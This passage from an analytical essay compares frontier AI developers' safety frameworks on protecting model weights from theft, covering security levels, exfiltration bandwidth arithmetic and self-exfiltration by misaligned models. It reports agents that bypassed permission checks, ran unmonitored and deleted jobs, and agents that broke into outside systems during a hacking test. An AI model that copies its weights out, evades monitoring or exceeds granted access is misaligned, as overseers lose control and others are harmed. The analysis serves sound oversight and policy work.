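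The argument is particularly strong for weight security. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. A developer that promised to stop until it could keep out the most capable states might have had to stop indefinitely. Meanwhile, its rivals would have trained similar models, perhaps with worse security, and a state could have stolen one of those.

But a promise that is hard to keep also puts pressure on the company. Under the old policy, a failure to secure the weights could have held up Anthropic's products, which gave its managers a strong reason to solve the problem or ask governments for help. A recommendation gives them much less reason to do either. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that companies should honour their thresholds even when they think a particular case should not count, because that is the purpose of a commitment. He now expects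 leading developers to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to carry out regardless of what competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it thinks would keep catastrophic risk low if every developer followed them. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone. It also made some commitments that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic still uses the name ASL-3 for protections it already has, but it no longer lists the controls that future models will need. Instead, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models are safe.

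### Where the policy calls for SL4

The recommendations are in a table with four thresholds. The table below includes only the security-related parts of the one in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon: the model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
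| Novel chemical or biological weapons: the model can replace scarce world-leading experts | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of use | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: the model could plausibly carry out serious sabotage | Report on the models, the monitoring and the risk | Limits on what models can reach, code review, monitoring |
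| Automated research: the model can replace Anthropic's researchers, or AI doubles the pace of AI progress | "Moonshot" security research; central records of AI development | Roughly SL4, and controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

Anthropic already treats its strongest models as past the threshold for known weapons, and it expects to meet its own security recommendation for that threshold. For novel weapons, it recommends SL4 to all companies but promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which don't cover well-placed insiders or the most skilled state attackers. It could therefore release a model above the novel-weapons threshold with security designed mainly to stop criminals and still be following its plan. It would have to explain the decision publicly and discuss whether it was meeting the recommendation. If its case relied heavily on other companies' models being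 dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, would have to approve.

SL4 also looks low for automated research. Anthropic recommends that developers show that theft, even by teams backed by leading states, would not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. SL4 is meant to protect only against those states' ordinary operations. A model that could replace the research staff of a leading AI company would probably be a top-priority target and so need SL5. Anthropic has some flexibility, because it would base the requirement on the strongest plausible attacker.

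That calculation leaves out attackers bound by a "credible industry-wide safety regime". If two rival developers had to apply the same safeguards, and inspectors checked both, a developer that stole the other's model would still have to run it under the shared rules, so the theft would do less harm. Both could also spend less on security, since each would have one fewer well-funded attacker to worry about. But a developer could steal a model and then leave the regime, or its government could steal one without the developer's knowledge. If the regime broke down, any weights that a developer had guarded lightly because of it would be easy to steal.

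Whether SL4 applies yet depends on two thresholds, both of which Anthropic has redefined. In February 2026 the novel weapons threshold covered models that could significantly help moderately resourced teams of experts. Since May it has instead covered models that can substitute for a specialist whose skills perhaps only a few hundred people in the world have. In July Anthropic specified that it would not count the research threshold as crossed if AI was greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. The new definitions look narrower, so they probably postpone SL4. Mowshowitz accepts the new research definition but worries that the weapons definition covers only one of the ways a model could help.

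It may also be hard to tell when a model has reached the research threshold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was less sure of its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. In one test that still separates the models, they have to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff once solved. Mowshowitz reports that the best internal model scored 62.8 percent, and that the company thinks 85 percent would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. The research organisation METR had already examined the company's February argument that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

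### The Roadmap's security goals

Anthropic (2026) publishes dated goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. They are not hard commitments, but the company reports on them publicly and tries not to lower a goal simply because it can't meet it. The table shows the goals relevant to weight security as of 19 October 2026.

| Goal | Target date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Done by 2 April, with two projects |
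| Plan and cost a research environment under extreme security | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Broadly done, with little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype that checks which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Done |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development and search them with AI for threats | 1 January 2027 | In progress |
| Complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | In progress; two areas added in October |

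Of the Roadmap's projects, the secure research environment comes closest to RAND's higher levels. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of the Roadmap, describes it as a small simulation of the company's main work on isolated networks, with limited remote connections and matching physical controls. In May Anthropic postponed the project and moved people to the general list of improvements. It also said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, when powerful AI might arrive. The postponement was probably sensible, because an isolated network is of little use while attackers still have easier ways into the company.

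By October the company had built prototype environments and run work in them to see how much productivity it would lose. It had listed the controls it needed and begun introducing them in its real systems. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

The other project, which Anthropic now calls inference verification, provides a way to check that an output came from a particular set of weights. The company has already added digital signatures to all its internal model traffic, which exposed one harmless fault. This should help against an intruder who alters a model, but it does nothing against one who only copies the weights.

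Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of top research teams as early as the start of 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but its deadline for the broad list of improvements is not until July. Finishing the list may not bring the company to SL4 either, since that level requires special hardware. The policy does not commit Anthropic to SL4 at the research threshold. The company's own plan for that threshold is to complete its security research projects, keep central records of AI development and search them for threats, assess its models' alignment, improve its red-teaming, and publish Risk Reports with outside review. Anthropic says it has largely completed the two research projects it chose but is still working on the central records.

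### What Anthropic said about theft in August 2026

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and the state of its protections. The second came out in mid-August 2026 and ran to 186 pages. A security blog's analysis, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), summarises its appendix on weight security. According to that summary, ASL-3 covers criminal hackers, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that attack through novel chains of zero-days, which are software flaws the vendor doesn't know about. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher bar of defending against the attackers ASL-3 excludes.

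In RAND's terms, the scope is roughly the OC3 class without its most dangerous insiders. It is less clear whether the scope includes governments that get in by ordinary means, such as a stolen password. Defences built for a crime syndicate would stop some of those operations. Mowshowitz reads the appendix as excluding states altogether and calls this "no good", because the theft of Anthropic's best internal model would be extremely bad.

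Anthropic's statement about its own security is good evidence, because a company has little to gain by admitting a weakness. Anthropic knows less about its competitors' security, but what it says about them is consistent with RAND's view that nobody could stop the most capable attackers.

The appendix lists ten controls, four of which make a stolen login less useful. Staff need hardware keys and authorised devices, privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and the network rejects sensitive operations from unapproved locations. Access to the weights requires two-party approval, so one dishonest or deceived employee can't get it alone. Only approved programs can run, and the network is divided into segments so that an intruder in one can't easily reach another. Two controls restrict copying by limiting how fast data can leave and where in the cloud it can go. Central monitoring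 looks for unusual activity. The public version redacts text in the caveats to six of the ten controls and doesn't show which six, so readers can't easily judge how well the controls work.

Anthropic also expects the problem to get worse. It keeps adding computing capacity from several providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. AI models are improving faster than defences, and they help attackers as well as defenders. Stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation also make stealing the weights more attractive, because they make it harder to use a model without safeguards in other ways.

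This last effect complicates the previous section's formula for expected harm, which assumed that better filters don't change the probability of theft. In the invented example, halving the harm that occurs with safeguards in place lowered the total from 2.0 to 1.6. Suppose the better filters also pushed some attackers towards theft, raising its probability from 0.2 to 0.25. The total would then be 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 6, or about 1.9, which would eliminate roughly two-thirds of the benefit. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, but it is a reason to improve filters and weight security together.

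### How much time a bandwidth limit gives

The limit on outgoing data is the easiest of the ten controls to quantify. The time needed to copy a model is its size divided by the speed at which data can leave. If an intruder could take out 1 gigabyte an hour without setting off an alarm, copying a 1-terabyte model would take 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would take 65 days.

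The delay is useful mainly because it gives the developer more chances to notice the copying. If the developer has a 5 percent chance of noticing each day, the thief has about a 12 percent chance of getting through 42 days undetected (0.95^42). With a daily chance of 1 percent, the thief succeeds about two times in three. The strength of the limit therefore depends on the developer's monitoring. The delay also shortens the thief's lead over open-weight models. If those models catch up about three months after a release, 42 days of copying use up nearly half of that lead.

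The 42-day figure assumes that data can leave through only one connection and that the thief can't shrink the file. A company with many customers may struggle to keep to one connection limited to 1 gigabyte an hour, because that is only enough for roughly 70,000 tokens of text a second. If it gives each of ten groups of servers its own allowance of that size, an intruder who can use all ten needs about four days. A thief might also compress the weights further and accept a slightly worse model. A network limit doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive, so the limit depends on physical security and controls over insiders.

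### Weight security and misaligned models

Anthropic also relies on weight security when it argues that its models are safe to use inside the company. A misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, might copy itself to outside servers and operate there. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, bases its assessment on evidence that the model is unlikely to attempt serious harm and on the argument that monitoring and security would probably stop an attempt. Model weight security is one of the measures meant to stop an attempt, and escape by copying the weights is one of six routes to disaster that the company examines.

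The same reasoning appears in earlier documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) includes security controls among the company's defences against sabotage by models, and Anthropic's separate assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 has an appendix on weight security. This reasoning is in tension with Anthropic's 2025 case for excluding insiders, in which the company said that the dangers from models doing AI research generally did not depend on theft of the weights.

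ASL-3 is not well suited to this purpose. It does not aim to protect against people with access to the systems that process the weights, and a model working as an agent inside the company may have similar access. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview cannot manage access controls, but that its skill in software and security makes it better at working around restrictions. Anthropic says that two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, have the strongest hacking abilities of any it has released. In April the company also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors posed a significant risk with Mythos Preview, but said the same level of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

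Unlike a human insider, a model can't carry a drive out of the building, and the company can record its actions and read much of its reasoning. A bandwidth limit should work well against it, because copying a terabyte would then take weeks of unusual traffic from a system the company is supposed to be watching.

Anthropic does not monitor all agent activity, however. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which an employee outside the monitoring system gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks and also ran unmonitored. Staff found out when one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. New controls would very likely have blocked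 the agents from skipping the checks, but monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of the sensitive machines.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low, mainly because of incidents in hacking tests. Mowshowitz thinks the rating should be at least low and is not convinced that the company can reliably stop future models from copying themselves out of its systems. This criticism seems fair based on the published evidence. Anthropic's claim that current models are unlikely to attempt this has more support than its claim that it would stop a capable model that tried.

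### If a state stole the newest model

If a foreign intelligence service used a novel attack to copy Anthropic's newest model and kept the copy secret, the theft would not in itself breach the policy, because ASL-3 excludes such attackers from its scope and SL4 is only a recommendation. Version 3.4 also has no procedure for dealing with a theft.

Anthropic filters its customers' requests, vets those who get exemptions and pays people to report jailbreaks, but none of this would affect a stolen copy of Claude, and the thieves could remove its trained refusals. In a statement on open weights published by Anthropic (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the most dangerous model may be one that a country trains in secret and gives only to its army and security service. A stolen copy of Claude could serve the same purpose without the cost of training.

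Anthropic's promises about reporting would still apply, provided it discovered the theft. Its next Risk Report would have to describe its security and any noteworthy departure from the practices it described earlier, though it could redact sensitive details. That report might be months away, because the policy requires extra reports only for more capable models, not for thefts. The company evidently thinks the law should treat a theft as serious, since its June 2026 proposal puts the unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights first in its definition of a "critical safety incident" (Anthropic, 2026).

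The recommendations on theft would be much harder to meet. For a model above the novel weapons or research threshold, Anthropic would need a strong argument that the theft had not made catastrophic harm significantly more likely, even though a state already had the weights. It would have to argue that the state would neither misuse the model nor lose control of it, with little evidence for either claim. If it couldn't make this argument, it would have to discuss the shortfall in a Risk Report, but it would not have to stop unless one of its competitor-dependent commitments applied. Anthropic could still protect its next model by finding out how the thieves got in, since an intruder who remains on the network could steal that one too.

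## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops Google's Gemini models, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The laboratory lists three later versions, most recently version 3.1 of 17 April 2026. In *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a post that introduced version 2.0, it explained that the framework needs weight security because "access to model weights allows removal of most safeguards". All four versions contain a similar sentence.

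### Security and deployment measures

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) separates security measures from deployment measures. Security measures keep people from copying or altering the weights without permission. Deployment measures, such as trained refusals, monitoring and account bans, limit what people can do with a model that Google runs. For each of its main capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, Google recommends a security level and sets out a process for choosing deployment measures.

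| Critical Capability Level | Recommended security | Deployment measures |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons: helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | SL2+ | Before outside release: refusals, monitoring, account bans, user verification and similar safeguards, with a safety case |
| Hacking: helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | SL2+ | Same as for weapons |
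| Harmful manipulation (exploratory): can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, adding severe expected harm | SL2+ | Same as for weapons |
| AI research, acceleration: its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | SL3 | Before outside release or high-risk internal use: limits on what the model can reach, monitoring, audits and alignment training, with a safety case |
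| AI research, automation: can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | SL4, for the whole field | Same as for acceleration |

Once a model passes the hacking threshold, Google must secure it before developing it further, because a thief can copy a model before its release. The model needs deployment safeguards only when Google gives outsiders access.

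Google also checks deployment safeguards and security differently. To support its assessment of deployment safeguards, it writes a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk of severe harm is acceptably low. An internal body must accept the safety case before Google releases a model that has passed a threshold. For security, Google describes penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and other assessments of its infrastructure, but it doesn't require a similar argument for each model. In the earlier formula for expected harm, the safety case mainly addresses the harm that occurs with safeguards in place. Google defines misuse to include the misuse of stolen models, but its framework has no procedure for estimating the probability of theft.

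Version 3.1 added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". One covers weapons, and the other covers models that might evade human oversight. Neither has a recommended security level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, criticises Google for not explaining the difference between significant and severe harm. The difference affects protection against theft, because a model that helps with weapons gets a recommended security level only if the harm counts as severe.

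### Security Level 2+

RAND doesn't intend SL2 to stop insiders or crime syndicates, so in version 3.1 Google defined an intermediate level, SL2+, which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Examples include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks on staff with sensitive access, round-the-clock incident response, and exercises that imitate attacks by skilled hacking groups. Some of those groups work for governments, so the measures might also stop some state operations, but Google doesn't make that a goal.

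These attackers roughly match RAND's OC3 class, for which RAND calls for SL3. In Google's scheme, SL3 may add measures that harden the infrastructure, stop data from leaving and prevent any employee from reaching the weights alone. The last of these is one of the most direct defences against an insider, so SL2+ looks incomplete for its stated purpose. However, Google's lists are only examples, and Google may already use this control.

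Google doesn't recommend stronger security for models that could help people build weapons because the people they would help most have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal them. This argument assumes that the thief and the user are the same person. An insider could steal a model and publish it, and those people could then download it. Google says that a leak could be highly damaging because some of these weapons are hard to defend against. In its framework report on Gemini 3 Pro, it calls its estimates of the harm in weapons scenarios highly uncertain because there is little historical data.

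On hacking risks, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the model. It expects automated defences and changes in society to limit the damage, so it doesn't think higher security justifies slowing innovation. This is a reasonable bet if defenders get the model first. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google initially gave the model to selected security specialists through the Fairwind Program. About two weeks later, on 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon*. A thief who copied the weights before that date would have had roughly what the vetted defenders had, and could have used it to attack software they hadn't yet repaired.

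### Why automated AI research gets the highest level

A stolen model that can do the work of an AI research team could help the thief build much more capable models, provided the thief has enough computers. Google thinks this could be catastrophic if nobody can defend against the resulting systems. It therefore recommends SL4 for this threshold even though the security may substantially slow innovation. It recommends only SL3 for the acceleration threshold because it expects the speed-up to come from models combined with the company's tools and working methods, so someone who stole only the weights would get only part of the speed-up.

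Google's recommendation has the same gap as Anthropic's. SL4 is designed to defend against states' ordinary operations, but states would probably make such a model a top-priority target.

The SL3 recommendation may also come too late. In version 2.0, the lower AI research threshold covered a model that had greatly sped up AI progress or could do so, for example by doubling its pace. Since version 3.0, it has covered only a model whose use has already sped up progress. Such a model may have been in use inside the company for months with weaker protection. Google sets alert thresholds to flag a model before it reaches that point. For AI research, it can base them on its own rate of progress, which it should be able to measure better than outsiders can.

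### From version 1.0 to version 3.1

Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* described five security levels of its own, numbered 0 to 4. They ranged from ordinary industry practice to a level that Google compared with the fifth in an early RAND paper. At the top level, people would generally have no access to the weights, even with a colleague's approval. Google put off specifying which capabilities called for which level. Version 2.0 (2025) adopted RAND's scale and gave each misuse threshold a level.

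| Version | Misuse thresholds | AI research thresholds | If security is not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | No level assigned | No level assigned | Google "would put on hold" development or deployment, or take other precautions |
| 2.0, February 2025 | SL2 | SL3 and SL4 | The response "may involve" a hold |
| 3.0, September 2025 | SL2 | SL3 and SL4 | No mention of a hold; Google may judge other security adequate |
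| 3.1, April 2026 | SL2+ | SL3 and SL4 | As in 3.0 |

The recommended levels, which were never strict requirements, have therefore stayed the same or risen since Google first assigned them, although the top level of the current scale is lower than that of the 2024 scale. However, Google weakened its promise to wait until security was ready. The 2024 promise had a loophole that let Google add more precise tests instead of stopping, but its stated purpose was that no model should reach a threshold without appropriate security.

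Version 3.0 (2025) replaced the hold with conditions under which Google considers a model acceptable for further development or deployment. This implies that Google would stop if a model failed them, but the conditions are easy to meet. A model meets them if its weights have the recommended level of security, or if Google judges their security adequate for another reason, such as matching or exceeding what other developers apply to similar models. A model also meets them if Google decides that the benefits of publishing its weights outweigh the risks. Version 3.1 made a small improvement by presenting these conditions as the rule instead of as examples.

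SL2+ is the clearest gain for weight security in any revision since 2.0, and the GovAI reviewer welcomes it, particularly for its attention to insiders. Google gave it little publicity. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced version 3.0, and Google later added a note to the post about version 3.1 that covers the new lower thresholds but omits the higher security level.

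### Security as a shared good

Google calls the safety and security of advanced models a global public good. Version 3.1 of the framework says that some of Google's measures would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations adopted similar protections, and that its recommended security levels would otherwise be of "limited social utility". The reasoning is that someone who wants a dangerous capability can steal a model that has it from the developer with the weakest security.

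This argument is stronger when more developers have the ability. Suppose, as an invented example, that three developers have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of losing its model to thieves in a given year. The chance that thieves get at least one is 49 percent (1 − 0.8³). If Google alone cuts its own risk to 5 percent, that chance falls to 39 percent, and if all three do so, it falls to 14 percent. Google's effort would achieve less if the thieves turned to the two easier targets. If Google is the only developer with the ability, the same effort cuts the chance of a theft from 20 percent to 5 percent. The argument is weakest for a model well ahead of its competitors, which is also the model a state would most want to steal.

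Google concedes in this clause that it can't contain a dangerous ability on its own. In version 2.0 it went further and wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend" on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, which allowed it to wait for them. Google removed that sentence in version 3.0, but the new exception for matching other developers' security has a similar effect. If every other developer kept its automated research model at SL2, Google could do the same and judge its security adequate under its own rules. If two developers had this exception, each could cite the other's security to justify its own, and neither would have to improve.

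The clause allows Google to do less, though Google can still do more on its own. If it did less, it would have to explain less than Anthropic would, because it hasn't promised to discuss publicly whether it meets its own recommendations.

In 2025, Google DeepMind called for common industry standards and warned that building the necessary security would take time. Companies can already cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its executive director told a legislative subcommittee, in testimony also titled *The AI Security Landscape*, that the Forum had set up a mechanism for sharing information about threats to advanced AI. Sharing this information can help members defend themselves, but it doesn't oblige anyone to reach SL3 or SL4, and some strong developers, such as Moonshot,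 are not members.

### What Google says it has achieved

In the framework, Google describes its security measures as state of the art and says its overall security may commonly exceed the levels it recommends. It doesn't say which level it has reached or which attackers it can stop. In August 2026, Anthropic said that no leading developer could keep out the most skilled states and well-placed insiders. That would include Google, but Anthropic has limited knowledge of a competitor's defences.

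The chapter on safety and security measures in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers training, safeguards that act while the model is running, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, control of the model's own actions, and trusted access, which includes the Fairwind Program. None of its section headings refers to weight theft, and most of these measures would offer little protection once the weights were stolen.

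The Argon report is more informative about whether the higher levels apply yet. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating some parts of the work. If that is right, Argon hasn't reached the lower research threshold, and Google's framework could recommend at most SL2+ for it.

Google also relies on weight security to stop a model from copying itself, though it acknowledges that RAND didn't design its scale for this purpose. Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. The GovAI reviewer notes that Google doesn't say who can block a release, what happens when internal teams disagree, or when outside experts take part and what they can see. The reviewer suggests that Google publish regular risk reports, as Anthropic does.

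### Google's own chips and data centres

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and runs its own data centres, while Anthropic depends on several providers whose security varies. Google can therefore apply one set of rules from the chip to the finished product, and fewer outside companies have staff who could access its model weights.

Google may also be able to build protective hardware that other developers would have to request from a supplier. The top level in version 1.0 included TPUs with confidential computing, which RAND lists at SL4, and separate groups of machines for training and running the most valuable models. Google doesn't mention either in version 3.1, which gives more general examples for SL4, such as isolating the weights and improving data-centre security, so it is unclear how much of the 2024 design the company has built.

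Owning its hardware does less to protect Google against insiders. Google's engineers can be bribed as easily as anyone else's, and a rule that nobody may access the weights alone slows research regardless of who owns the chips. Google also still buys parts and software from suppliers, and RAND's experts thought that attacks through suppliers would often work for states. A flaw in infrastructure shared across the company could expose several models at once. Google is still probably better placed than most developers to reach SL4, which makes it harder for Google to justify waiting for the rest of the field.

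### If a state stole a model past a threshold

If a foreign intelligence service stole a Google model that had passed the hacking threshold, Google would not necessarily have fallen short of SL2+, because that level is aimed at insiders and at outside attackers who don't work for states. The theft would be harder to excuse if the service had recruited an employee.

If someone noticed the theft, Google's incident responders could look for the intruders and close the route they used. The framework has no plan for the stolen copy, and Google's filters and account bans would not affect it.

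If a model's weights were stolen, Google's internal reviewers could reopen its safety case, since the framework allows for updates after an incident. When Google assesses the risk of a release, it considers whether other public models have the same ability with weaker safeguards, because its own release then adds little danger. If the stolen copy later leaked to the public, it would count as such a model. The leak would therefore make it easier to justify keeping the original on the market and using weaker security for other models of similar ability, even though the total danger had increased.

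Google would also have to decide whether to tell a government. It "aims" to share relevant information with the authorities when a model past a threshold poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. A theft by a state probably fits that description, but Google makes the judgement itself. Its examples of what it might share are the model's characteristics, test results and plans for safeguards, but they don't include what the thieves took and how, which a government would want to know first. The theft could also prompt an early review of the framework, which Google otherwise reviews at least once a year.

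The consequences would be worse if the stolen model could automate AI research, because the state could use it to build stronger models. Under version 1.0, the theft would have been good evidence that Google's security wasn't ready for its next model, and Google would have had to pause or take other precautions. Under version 3.1, Google could continue if it judged that its security matched that of its competitors.

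## The frameworks of OpenAI, Meta and xAI

Anthropic and Google refer to RAND's security levels in their frameworks, so readers can tell roughly which attackers each company aims to stop. OpenAI and Meta promise to protect their weights but don't say how strong an attacker they aim to stop. xAI sets a standard, but it doesn't cover attacks by states.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. METR looks for nine elements, including capability thresholds and weight security, and finds all nine in OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks but only six in xAI's. The xAI framework lacks conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations and a commitment to test models at their full ability.

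Eleven of the twelve frameworks include weight security. METR recorded only whether a company addresses the subject, so a vague promise counts as much as a precise one. None of the nine elements covers what a developer should do after a theft. The table below compares what the three companies say about attackers and about stopping. It uses Meta's current framework, which replaced the one METR examined.

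| Company | Framework | Attackers it aims to keep out | When development must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2, 15 April 2025 | "External and internal adversaries" of unstated strength | At the Critical level, until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security for it |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2, 8 April 2026 | "External or internal threats" of unstated strength | At the critical threshold, unless catastrophic risks are acceptable |
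| xAI | Risk Management Framework, 2025 | Motivated attackers who don't work for a state | No condition |

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model at the High threshold makes existing kinds of severe harm significantly more likely, while one at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented kind of threat.

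| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Hacking | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
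| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Outperforms human research scientists, or makes AI progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

OpenAI requires security controls for a model that reaches High in any of the three areas. If the area is biology or hacking, it also requires safeguards against misuse before releasing the model to outsiders. A model that reaches High in hacking needs further safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use.

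OpenAI's framework requires only security controls for models that reach the High level in self-improvement, so protection depends entirely on preventing theft of the weights. OpenAI has not yet had to rely on this rule alone. Its GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026, fixed 78 percent of a set of 41 real bugs from the company's research, below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of High ability. Astra needs strong security anyway because of its hacking ability.

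It is less clear whether OpenAI may develop a High model before its security is ready. The company says such models must have "appropriate security controls as they are developed", which, read strictly, rules this out. But it expressly makes only release conditional on safeguards, and it calls for a halt to development only when a model is Critical. If the controls were late, OpenAI would be breaking a general requirement, but it has stated no consequence for doing so.

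### The controls and how anyone would check them

OpenAI's security practices for High models are sensible and fairly general. Staff get only the access their jobs require and log in from managed devices with more than one form of identification. OpenAI divides its networks into segments, encrypts data, vets suppliers, monitors its systems around the clock and hires people to attack them. Access to a model "may require additional approvals". RAND's measures for SL3 are firmer, since they include approval by more than one person.

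On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a companion framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists encryption, detailed logs and approval by several people among the protections for unreleased weights. The company also screens employees and contractors, looks for unusual activity among them and by default restricts what a running model can send out.

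None of this specifies which attackers OpenAI expects to stop. "External and internal adversaries" could mean an amateur hacker and a careless contractor, or a foreign intelligence service and an engineer it has recruited. OpenAI stated the purpose more plainly in its first framework, from December 2023, where it promised to tailor security to high-risk models "to prevent model exfiltration", but it didn't name an attacker there either.

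OpenAI promises regular outside audits and says it will publish summaries of the findings. It aligns its controls with general security standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2. An audit against these can show that a company has the controls it describes and operates them properly, but not that they would defeat an attacker with a hundred specialists and a year to work. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar complaint about the safeguards in general: OpenAI says little about how sure it must be that they work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

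OpenAI also makes the final judgement internally. Its leadership appoints the members of a Safety Advisory Group, which advises on safeguards. The leadership can reject that advice or decide without the group, but a board committee oversees these decisions and the board can reverse them.

### Astra and the first use of the Critical rule

In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out what security a Critical model would need. Its framework therefore required it to halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards and security controls. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

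In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, posted on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model was Critical in hacking. It added protection and encryption for the model's weights, isolated its test environments, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls.

Some of OpenAI's AI agents had already broken into systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, while taking a hacking test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models while staff secured the research systems. The largest planned training run was still on hold, but smaller ones continued. The company restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it declared Astra Critical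 and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

Whether OpenAI kept to its own rule depends on what "specified" means. The company set stricter requirements and held back work that failed them, to its own disadvantage, so the rule had some effect. But some work on Astra that met the new requirements continued throughout, and OpenAI has not published a Critical security standard. Outsiders can't tell what the company specified, or whether it considered theft by a state. On 18 August OpenAI promised to develop the framework further, but version 2 remains in force.

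Theft was also not the main reason for the delay. OpenAI says Astra could cause severe harm if malicious people used it for attacks or if it took harmful actions that nobody authorised. The first risk includes attacks by someone with a stolen copy, but most of the safeguards OpenAI describes against that risk work only on its own servers. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's post of 18 November, similarly emphasises alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a closed-off environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring.

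Some of this work should still make theft harder, because a network that stops a model from reaching the internet also gives a human intruder fewer ways to send out a terabyte of weights. But OpenAI built these controls mainly to contain models, and they don't address every way a person might take the weights.

### What the Astra system card covers

A system card is the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, has a short section on security. In it, OpenAI says it limits what data can leave its systems, has dedicated controls and alarms for weight theft, and has teams that detect intrusions, track hostile groups and manage insider risk. Elsewhere in the card, it says it encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training, and restricts access to them.

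OpenAI doesn't say in the security section which class of attacker these measures should keep away from the weights. The attackers it describes in the card are those who might misuse Astra. They include states, lone attackers and insiders who might make biological weapons, and, for hacking, both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations.

The card is a public summary of a longer internal report, and OpenAI leaves out details that could help an attacker. That concern justifies withholding how an alarm works, but it is a poor reason not to say whether the controls should stop a crime syndicate or an intelligence service, since Anthropic has published roughly that information about itself.

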